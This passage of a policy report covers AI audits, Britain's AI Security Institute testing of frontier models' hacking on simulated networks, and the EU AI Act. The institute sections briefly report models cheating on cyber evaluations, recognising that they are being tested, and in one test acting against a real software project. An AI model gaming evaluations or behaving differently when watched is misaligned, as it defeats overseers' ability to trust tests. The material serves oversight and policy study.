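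The department's commissioner since early 2026 is Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget and staff, and that a new research division will help with complicated investigations. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes Levine's strategy as enforcing the laws the city already has. The department must divide its attention between hiring software and hidden fees, personalised prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Any fines the city has issued under Local Law 144 have attracted little notice. Better enforcement will not help with an employer that has adjusted its weights to stay outside the rule.

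Wright and colleagues would close that gap by covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever the employer does with the score. They would also require employers to file their audits in one public place. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires only notices. According to Cunningham and Witt, courts there may consider an employer's bias testing when judging a discrimination claim. An employer in Connecticut may therefore benefit from testing its software, whereas one in New York can harm itself by publishing the results.

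Local Law 144 led some employers to avoid AI hiring tools even though nobody was enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Whether this helped applicants is unknown, because they went back to being judged by people, and no law makes employers publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

### What an audit of a frontier developer needs

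A hiring audit is a fixed calculation on a table of applicants. No such calculation exists for whether a company can keep its most capable model from helping with a cyberattack. The most detailed proposal for answering that question, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), is to have independent experts check developers' claims about safety and security using non-public information. Several of the paper's 48 contributors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, so they have a stake in the idea as well as expertise.

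An auditor needs a standard to audit against. Accountants have detailed rules on what counts as revenue, but AI auditors have much less to work with. Brundage and colleagues would use the company's own safety policies, any laws that apply, and industry best practice. Company policies can be vague, as the disputes under SB 53 showed, and the industry is still working out what best practice is. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that even New York's rules, which specify the formula, leave the auditor to decide how to examine the tool and interpret the evidence.

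The auditor also needs access to unreleased models, incident reports, records of how the company uses its computers, and the staff who run the tests. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor correctly assesses one part of a company but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. Without this access, an auditor might test a public chatbot thoroughly and never learn of an internal model with fewer safeguards, or might approve a filter that engineers relax a week later. An audit of OpenAI's public products could have found nothing wrong before the Hugging Face hack, which came out of an internal test.

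To keep auditors independent, New York bars those with a financial interest in the employer or the software maker. But the client still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, keep auditing separate from consulting, and wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits. In other fields, auditors often have to avoid depending on one client for more than 10% or 15% of their fees. Auditors of frontier AI developers would find such a limit difficult to meet because there are so few developers. An audit firm that worked only for the accord's six signatories, and charged them all the same, would get about 17% of its income from each.

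Few people are competent to audit AI developers, because the work takes knowledge of AI evaluation, computer security and company governance, and sometimes of biology or nuclear weapons. Many of the people who know enough about frontier models own shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the lead auditor should own no such shares, but that specialists who do could help with narrow technical questions if they disclose their holdings. New York City does not approve the auditors who work under its hiring law. For audits of AI developers, Brundage and colleagues want a system for accrediting auditors and a body to inspect their work, like the board that has overseen American accountants since the Enron scandal.

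Finally, failing an audit has to have consequences, and in New York it has none. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers and government buyers will insist on good audits, and they want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason. This would put pressure on companies that need insurance or public contracts, but it would not stop a company determined to release a dangerous model. Stopping such a company would take legal powers of the kind that some bills in Congress propose, along with licences for private verifiers.

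### Four levels of assurance

An audit can be anything from a few weeks of questions to years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an auditor has relied on the company's word.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and some internal information about it | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
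| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Also test logs, safety documents, computing records and staff from several departments | Hidden systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, decisions and relevant staff, with constant monitoring | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also the hardware, with unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

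At AAL-1, an auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This finding depends on the company having supplied the right model and truthful documents. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the tested model is the one customers use. AAL-4 is meant for cases in which nobody will accept the company's claims without verification, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

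Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers. When they wrote in January 2026, only a few assessments had reached even AAL-1, including METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging its work. They thought AAL-2 would be possible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if somebody invested heavily in the methods. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

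The levels are useful for interpreting the accord's audit requirement, which sets no minimum depth for the audit. A company could apparently satisfy it with a short review of a single model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to a more intrusive arrangement, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI made a similar commitment that month. These evaluators could read internal discussions and ask an engineer why a test was cut short, without having to know in advance which document to request. This would provide some of the access Brundage and colleagues associate with their higher levels, but the evaluators would not necessarily be conducting an audit and might never publish a verdict.

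In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says that the company had started working with embedded evaluators by November. He also proposes that Congress include both audits and embedded evaluators in a law on frontier AI. For now, the arrangement is voluntary, so a company can ask its evaluators to leave.

Some evidence suggests that deeper access is worthwhile. In 2026, outside testers found gaps in one company's internal monitoring, and the company then took steps to close them. But the terms of access matter as much as the depth. An evaluator working inside a company's offices could still face limits like those on the Hugging Face investigation, and readers of the findings would need to know about those limits.

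### Cost, secrets, capture and speed

Objections to compulsory audits usually begin with cost. A $1 million audit would take only 0.2% of the revenue of a company with $500 million, the point at which SB 53's main duties begin. It would take 20% of the revenue of a start-up with $5 million, which is a good reason to match the depth of an audit to the danger. The demand on skilled staff may be a larger burden than the fee, because they have to answer the auditor's questions when they could be fixing safety problems. Automation and shared audits could reduce this burden, though New York's experience with pooled data suggests that sharing has risks.

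Companies also worry, with some justification, that audits could expose their secrets. An auditor who has seen the weights of one company's model may soon work for a rival, and thieves may target the auditor's laptop. Other industries have ways to reduce such risks. Before a merger, for instance, a "clean team" can examine the other company's confidential records while staying out of any decision in which the information could be misused. AI auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and publish a shortened report while giving the full one to the board and the regulator. Software can also let an outsider test a model without copying it. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried one such system, PySyft, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

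Secrecy leaves the public dependent on the auditor's honesty, which makes capture a more serious objection. Capture means that a supervisor gradually comes to see things as the supervised company does, even without a bribe. American bank regulators have long kept examiners inside the biggest banks, and David Beim's review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York after the 2008 financial crisis found that its supervisors had been too deferential. Evaluators embedded in AI companies would face the same temptation to defer, perhaps more strongly, since many of them could expect to work for one of those companies later.

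One remedy is to rotate auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes the partner in charge of a company's audit hand over after five years, and European law generally makes listed companies change audit firms after ten. Five years is a long time in AI, so AI auditors' terms would have to be much shorter. But a new auditor needs months to learn how a company works, and so few people are qualified that the replacement might well have come from one of the company's competitors.

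A stronger remedy is to let the regulator choose the auditor. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely than the usual ones to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the choice of auditor alone mattered. Pollution also has legal limits and instruments to measure it, which frontier AI mostly lacks. Still, this evidence is much better than any for letting companies choose their own auditors. Brundage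 and colleagues would forbid companies to pay their own auditors at AAL-3 and wanted progress on other ways of paying them by the end of 2026.

The last objection is that the next model makes any audit out of date. A yearly audit, as New York requires, would be close to useless for frontier models. If task length keeps doubling every four months, the newest model at the end of the year could handle tasks eight times as long as the one the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose checking some things more often than others. Auditors would review a company's management once or twice a year, and again whenever it trained or released an important model or had a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor for smaller changes, such as a relaxed filter. Each certificate would state the conditions it depends on, and would lapse or drop to a lower level when they changed.

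This is sensible, but it requires agreement on which changes matter. If every update cancelled the certificate, companies would never have a valid one, but if only a new model cancelled it, a company could remove a safeguard and stay certified. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled which changes should count. Continuous access keeps audits up to date, but it also keeps the same people close to the company for longer, which makes capture more likely. A regulator could reduce that risk by having a second team repeat part of the work without warning, as the researchers did in Gujarat. It would need staff who could recognise a bad audit, and New York's department missed most of the possible problems in 32 fairly simple audits.

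## Government testing: Britain's AI Security Institute

A city department that struggles to check simple hiring audits has little chance of judging whether a frontier model could break into a power company. In 2023 the British government started hiring people with the expertise to make that judgment. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities, often before release, but it has no legal power to make a company provide a model for testing or to stop a release.

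### Expertise first

In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out, the British government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI at Bletchley Park. A new government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to put more weight on crime and national security.

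None of this needed a statute, so it was quick. By February 2024, AISI had added 23 researchers since October and begun testing models before release. That was ten months after the announcement, only slightly longer than California's SB 53 took to go from introduction to signature.

The institute's technical team had passed 30 people by May 2024. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech given as minister for AI, Narayan (2026) said it had over a hundred. The institute's budget was about £66 million a year in 2025. Job advertisements that year offered technical staff roughly £65,000 to £145,000, which is high for the civil service but low for a frontier developer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with drawing top technical people into government anyway. They add that ten other countries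 have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

### From an offer of access to a published result

The institute needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model. The main exception is a model whose weights anyone can download. In July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of one such model, the Chinese Kimi K3.

The developer also has to agree to the conditions of the test. Companies normally release their models with filters that block dangerous requests, but as a "trusted testing partner" AISI can have these disabled. The test measures what the model can do without them, which is more than an ordinary customer could get out of it. Governments need to know this because thieves may steal a model's weights and users sometimes find ways around the filters. The institute tests the filters separately. When it examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5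 in spring 2026, it tested both the model's hacking ability and the company's protections against misuse, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

The institute also studies biology, chemistry, persuasion and whether models follow their developers' intentions, but its cyber tests give the clearest record of change. They come in two forms. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. Each challenge tests one skill at one of four levels of difficulty, from technical non-expert to expert. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to link dozens of steps into a complete attack. *That Mythos moment*, by the London law firm Stephenson Harwood, notes that the institute has run the same cyber tests since 2023, so it can compare a new model directly with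 older ones.

A model's score depends on how much computation the testers allow. The institute caps the number of tokens (small chunks of text) that a model can read and write in each attempt. In its range tests in April 2026, the best model was still improving when it reached the cap of 100 million tokens. A model may therefore fail only because it ran out of tokens, and a criminal or a hostile state can set a higher cap.

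Staff also have to check how the model got its result. In July 2026 AISI announced that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. It has since released software that helps testers follow what an AI agent did, because a successful run can produce far more text than anyone could read closely.

The tests can be fast. From 10 to 13 November 2026, the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, on the institute's hardest range. OpenAI then released the model within about a week. The institute published its results on 1 December, 18 days after the last test, so the public could use the model for about two weeks before seeing them.

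No statute requires the institute to publish anything. Under a policy from February 2024, it keeps the details of its methods confidential, so that nobody can train a model to pass its tests, and publishes selected results, leaving out commercial secrets and information that could harm national security. The institute makes these choices itself, but ministers could overrule it because it is part of the government. It also has a reason to be tactful, since a company that disliked one publication could refuse access to its next model.

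### The test networks of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulation of an attack on a small and weakly defended company network. The attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of the expert capture-the-flag challenges. No model could solve any of these before April 2025.

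GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete the range. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

The institute responded by building harder ranges. It spent five months building the hardest, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. The network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models nevertheless broke in on every completed run.

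| Results published | Model | Range | Successful runs | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | Not given |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | None |
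| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

The December figures come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

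Some of these comparisons are uncertain because they rest on few attempts. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, and six in ten with a rate between about 26% and 88%, so the apparent doubling on The Last Ones between April and May could be luck. The December result is much firmer, because twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a true rate of at least about 74%, and the same company's earlier model never succeeded.

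The conditions of the test matter more than the statistics. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. A real company might have noticed the intruder and cut it off. The result shows that the models can find their own route through a fairly well-protected network when nobody interferes, but not how often they would succeed against alert defenders.

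The institute has also estimated how quickly the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone is doubling. Its estimate was every eight months in November 2025 and every 4.7 months by February 2026. Over a year, the first rate multiplies task length by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the February trend. It was unclear in the spring whether the two models had started a faster trend or made a single jump. Zero Energy took five months to build, and at the February rate the ability it was meant to measure would have slightly more than doubled in that time.

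### What the results changed

The tests clearly affected official advice. On the day the Zero Energy results came out, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), telling every organisation that its risks had changed. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the instructions for IT teams, which are to connect fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours. The advice is useful to companies with the staff to follow it, but it is not binding.

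The effect on OpenAI is harder to separate from what the company already believed. Its safety framework rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" if the model meets either of two tests. The first is finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. The second is planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" at launch, and the institute later said its results supported that rating for both models. Zero Energy is better evidence on the second test than on the first, because it is a single simulated network and the first test requires many real systems.

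Independent support for the rating still has some value because OpenAI would then find it difficult to lower the rating quietly. The rating may have more legal weight in California than in Britain. California's SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its own framework, which calls for stronger safeguards for "Critical" models, and Britain has no equivalent law.

The results did not stop the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, and no British authority could have stopped it under the institute's arrangements. The release was not necessarily a mistake, because the institute tested the model with its cyber safeguards off, while customers get it with them on. The safety of the release depends mostly on how well those safeguards work, which the range test did not measure.

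Tests of safeguards probably change products more than tests for dangerous capabilities do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. A developer can fix a faulty filter without cancelling the launch, so it has much more reason to welcome that finding than a finding that its model is too dangerous to release.

Ministers have also considered changing the law, though mainly in response to earlier events. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, said the government would consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities. It would look at risks from AI systems that escape human control and at how to report serious incidents and near misses. The government had also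 used frontier models to search its own systems in two pilots, which helped find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities. *When AI Leaves the Lab* is one of the government's accounts of this work.

The institute also warns the prime minister directly. The government published AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 30 November. Burnham told a parliamentary committee the same day that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He wants the G20 group of large economies to reach an agreement in 2027, when Britain holds the group's presidency. The institute's view was that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

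### What the tests can miss

A test stops being informative once every model passes it. In April, the institute wrote that ranges without defences would soon fail to distinguish between the strongest models. Zero Energy was one of its responses to this problem, but its success rates were useful for only one round of testing. They no longer separate the two Astra models, though time and cost still do. GPT-6.2 Astra was about 2.8 times as fast as its predecessor and cost about 40% as much. The institute plans ranges with active monitoring and people or software that respond to an attack, and it wants to track how AI performs against real systems. Both would stay informative for longer, but they also take longer to set up and are riskier to run.

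The institute can also test only the models it receives. Its December results cover only OpenAI's models, although it expects to test other companies' models on the same range. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access to models before release, on which the institute's whole approach depends, has been under threat. The Cabinet Office announced in October that testing of the latest generation had begun "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". This suggests that the institute now needs the US government's goodwill as well as the companies'.

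Some models also recognise that they may be in a test, which makes their good behaviour there weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. In July 2026 one of the institute's tests went wrong when a model acted against a real software project. The institute shut off access to the models the same day and briefed the authorities, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Even an accurate test gives defenders only limited warning. The institute estimates that models with downloadable weights are four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If that gap holds, a downloadable model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra could appear between March and June 2027. Users could remove its safeguards, and no agreement between the institute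 and OpenAI would apply to it.

### Whether the institute should have legal powers

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for legislation, the new British government promised binding requirements for companies working on the most powerful AI models. During 2025 ministers put more emphasis on existing regulators, telling Parliament that most AI should be regulated at the point of use by the bodies that already oversee sectors such as medicine and finance. This approach is reasonable for a tool that reads X-rays, but it works less well for a general-purpose model that might attack any of those sectors, because a hospital regulator has no way of examining the model before its release.

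After the Hugging Face hack, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September 2026 to ask whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient or was considering statutory requirements. Her letter, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), also asked what companies had to report and whether that was adequate. In October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not commit to a power over releases. In its announcement, the Cabinet Office advised developers that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but this advice is not binding.

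Narayan compared the institute with Britain's first factory inspectors. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that laws are not enough without expert institutions, and the failure of the earlier laws supports this. But the comparison also supports giving such institutions legal powers. Under the 1833 Act, an inspector could enter a working mill, question the people there and impose fines. If the inspectors had needed an invitation, they would have visited the better mills.

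The main reason to give the institute a legal right of access is that voluntary access is least dependable for the models that most need testing. A company gains from cooperating when it expects a good result or a list of faults it can fix, but it has the strongest reason to refuse when it suspects that the result will be bad or that the test will delay a launch. A legal right would also cover new developers that have no relationship with the government, and the institute could publish critical results with less fear of losing access to the next model.

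Supporters of the present arrangement can point to what it has achieved, such as the institute's four days of testing GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off. A company facing a legal demand might involve its lawyers, argue about what the law covers and hand over only what it had to. Companies' engineers now have a reason to explain odd results to the institute, and they might stop if a regulator could use their answers against their employer. A statute might also specify tests, and Zero Energy would have been obsolete by the time Parliament had approved it as the standard.

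These are good arguments against a detailed testing law or against turning the institute into a licensing authority, but they are weaker against a simple duty to provide access. Such a law could let the institute choose the tests, protect trade secrets, and apply only when a company refused to cooperate. Most tests would then continue as they do now. Britain could also separate inspection from enforcement, as the United States does with nuclear plants, by giving the institute the right to see a model and another body any power to stop its release. It is hard to predict how much less candid companies would be under such a law, because no frontier developer has yet been compelled to deal with the institute.

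A British law would have limited reach because the companies with the strongest models are American and train them mostly outside Britain. Parliament could require developers to give the institute access to a model before selling it to British customers, but a developer could respond by releasing it elsewhere first, and the United States might object on the developer's behalf. The requirement would work only if the company valued its British customers more than keeping the model to itself for a few more weeks. The threat of losing those customers might be enough to obtain a four-day test, but it would be much less likely to make a company abandon a model that it could sell everywhere else.

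## A broad statute and its technical standards: the EU AI Act

The European Union has the legal powers over frontier developers that Britain's institute lacks, and a market of about 450 million people that few developers want to give up. Its AI Act of 2024 is probably the broadest AI statute. It covers AI used for anything from marking exams to controlling borders, as well as the general-purpose models that many of these systems run on. The Act states general duties and leaves most of the technical detail to documents that officials and engineers can change without a new law. Legislators hoped this would keep the Act up to date. But the engineers had not finished their part of this detail when the main duties were due to apply, and the EU postponed those duties.

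### From proposal to application

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps to enforce this one, published its draft on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then had to agree on a text. The draft dealt only with AI designed for specific purposes, such as ranking job applicants, and did not define general-purpose AI, as Tekla Emborg pointed out in Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023). ChatGPT came out in November 2022, during the negotiations. The negotiators added rules for general-purpose models, argued until the final weeks over the most capable models, and reached a deal in December 2023.

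The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. The strictest rules for AI systems apply to "high-risk" ones. These include stand-alone systems used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, lending or policing, and safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and toys.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, for example on social scoring |
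| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; labels for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on "nudification" apps |
| 2 December 2027 (first planned for August 2026) | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 (first planned for August 2027) | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

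The last three dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments to the Act.

The duties will therefore apply to stand-alone high-risk systems about 80 months after the proposal, and to AI in regulated products after about 88. Of the four delays, deciding took about 40 months, up to August 2024. Taking effect accounts for the remaining 40 and 48 months, of which the Omnibus added 16 and 12, respectively. Neither total includes the time the Commission took to notice the problem before 2021, or the time regulators will need to enforce the duties after 2027. Even on the slower trend, a doubling every seven months, the length of the tasks that AI can do grows roughly 2,800-fold in 80 months.

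### How a standard acquires legal force

The Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. The rules for New York's hiring law, by contrast, include a formula. Since 1985, EU legislators have set the goals for product regulation, and engineers have written harmonised standards, which are detailed specifications of how to meet those goals. Each standard passes through four stages.

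1. The Commission requests it. In May 2023 it asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a set of AI standards by 30 April 2025.
2. A technical committee drafts it. National standards bodies send the experts, many of whom work for companies, and the committee tries to reach consensus.
3. The national bodies comment and vote on the draft, and normally vote again on the final text.
4. The Commission checks that the standard does what it asked for and publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*.

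Once a harmonised standard is published, the law presumes that a company following it meets the duties the standard covers. The standard is voluntary, but a company that does not follow it must show by other means that its system complies. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, which gives the Commission a reason to check drafts closely.

The AI standards ran late partly because the Commission requested them more than a year before the Act was final, so the drafters were working from a text that kept changing. Existing international standards were of limited help because most of them cover how a company manages risks to itself, while the Act protects other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Engineers also have no agreed test for whether a hiring tool respects an applicant's rights, as they have long had for a lift's brakes. The first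 AI draft, on quality management, reached public comment in October 2025, six months after the whole set was due. That month CEN and CENELEC agreed to let the most delayed drafts skip the final vote.

In September 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, still opposed delaying the Act and stressed that the standards must be ready, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. On 19 November the Commission proposed a delay. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the proposal tied the new start to the readiness of the standards, with December 2027 as the latest date for stand-alone systems. The final law, the Omnibus, sets fixed dates instead. Fixed dates are safer because a standards committee full of company experts could otherwise have delayed their employers' duties by working slowly. But the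 standards could miss these dates too. The Omnibus took eight months from proposal to publication, so at the same pace the Commission would have to propose any further postponement by about April 2027.

The duties were already in the statute, so companies could in principle have met them without any standards. Large companies might have managed this, but a small one would have paid consultants to guess what "appropriate" meant, and paid them again when the standards came out. Many governments were not ready either. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about the contact point for their market regulators. The Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself when standards are late, but the Commission proposed the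 postponement instead.

### The parts built to adjust

The Act has several parts that can change faster than the statute.

| Part | Pace so far | Used? |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Just over nine months to write, ten weeks late | Yes, since August 2025 |
| Commission guidelines | For general-purpose models, 15 days before the duties applied; for high-risk systems, due in February 2026 and still a draft that July | Yes |
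| Commission's power to amend the compute threshold and the high-risk list | After the Commission decides, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, or six if extended | Apparently not |
| Commission's power to classify a model as risky whatever its computation | The experts who can raise the alarm took office in June 2026 | Apparently not |
| Scheduled reviews | Yearly for the bans and the high-risk list; every four years for most other parts, starting in 2028 | Not the source of the Omnibus |

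About a thousand people from companies, universities and campaign groups helped write the code, under independent chairs. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all three, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Like the White House accord, the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still comply with the Act in some other way, and the Commission can fine it if it fails. The code is a good example of how soft law can work when a binding rule backs it.

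Guidelines are the quickest tool, although they tend to arrive at the last minute. The Commission published its guidance for model providers on 18 July 2025, and the duties it covered began on 2 August (EUbusiness, *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Guidelines show how the Commission will apply the law, but they do not bind companies or courts.

The Commission can change the threshold and the list by "delegated act", without the full legislative procedure. EU law allows this only for non-essential parts of a statute, so the Commission could not have postponed the high-risk duties by itself.

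The Act's yearly reviews seem frequent compared with those of most legislation, but other reviews happen only every four years. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 4,000-fold between those four-yearly reviews. The Omnibus, the largest change to the Act so far, came from a wider effort to simplify the EU's digital rules.

### A threshold that ages

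The heaviest duties on model providers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider then has to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

Computation is a practical trigger because developers can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. Larger training runs had also generally produced more capable models by December 2023, when the negotiators settled on 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission explained that this threshold covered the most advanced models at the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The threshold does not mark a point at which models are known to become dangerous.

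A common rule of thumb gives the number of operations, C, as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters and the same data would come to 9.4 × 10^24, just under it.

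The threshold ages in two opposite ways. Computation gets cheaper, so more and more ordinary models cross the line. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above it. Training also gets more efficient, so a model below the line can match one that used to be above it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If the halving time is H months, then after t months the same performance needs

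C(t) = C(0) × 2^(−t/H)

Twenty-eight months passed between August 2024 and December 2026. If H is eight months, a model as good as one trained with 10^25 operations in 2024 now needs about 9 × 10^23 operations, or one eleventh as many. This estimate is loose, because the paper's range for H, from 5 to 14 months, implies a reduction by a factor of 4 to nearly 50.

The Commission can change the threshold, but it would first have to decide what the threshold is for. It should rise if it is meant to cover only the few most advanced models, as those models advance, but fall if it is meant to cover every model above some fixed level of danger, even though that would bring in hundreds of models that developers consider routine.

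The threshold also ignores computation at the time of use. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It works through a problem before answering and does better on many tasks when it has more time to do so. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. The British institute's cyber tests showed the same effect.

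Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that regulators can define training computation clearly. They ask whether it should include computation used to generate synthetic training data, failed training runs, or learning that continues after release. The Act's preamble includes synthetic data generation, but the other two questions leave developers some room to calculate a total below the threshold.

One alternative is to apply the duties when a model shows a dangerous ability. This is closest to what legislators care about, and the Act already partly works this way, since computation only creates a presumption and the Commission can also consider test results and the number of users. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a majority of the Act's expert panel can alert the Commission to a model, which the Commission may then classify as a systemic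 risk. But somebody has to test a model before a capability trigger can apply to it, and tests go out of date too. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that experts disagree about which properties are dangerous, and that one purpose of regulation is to find out which ones are.

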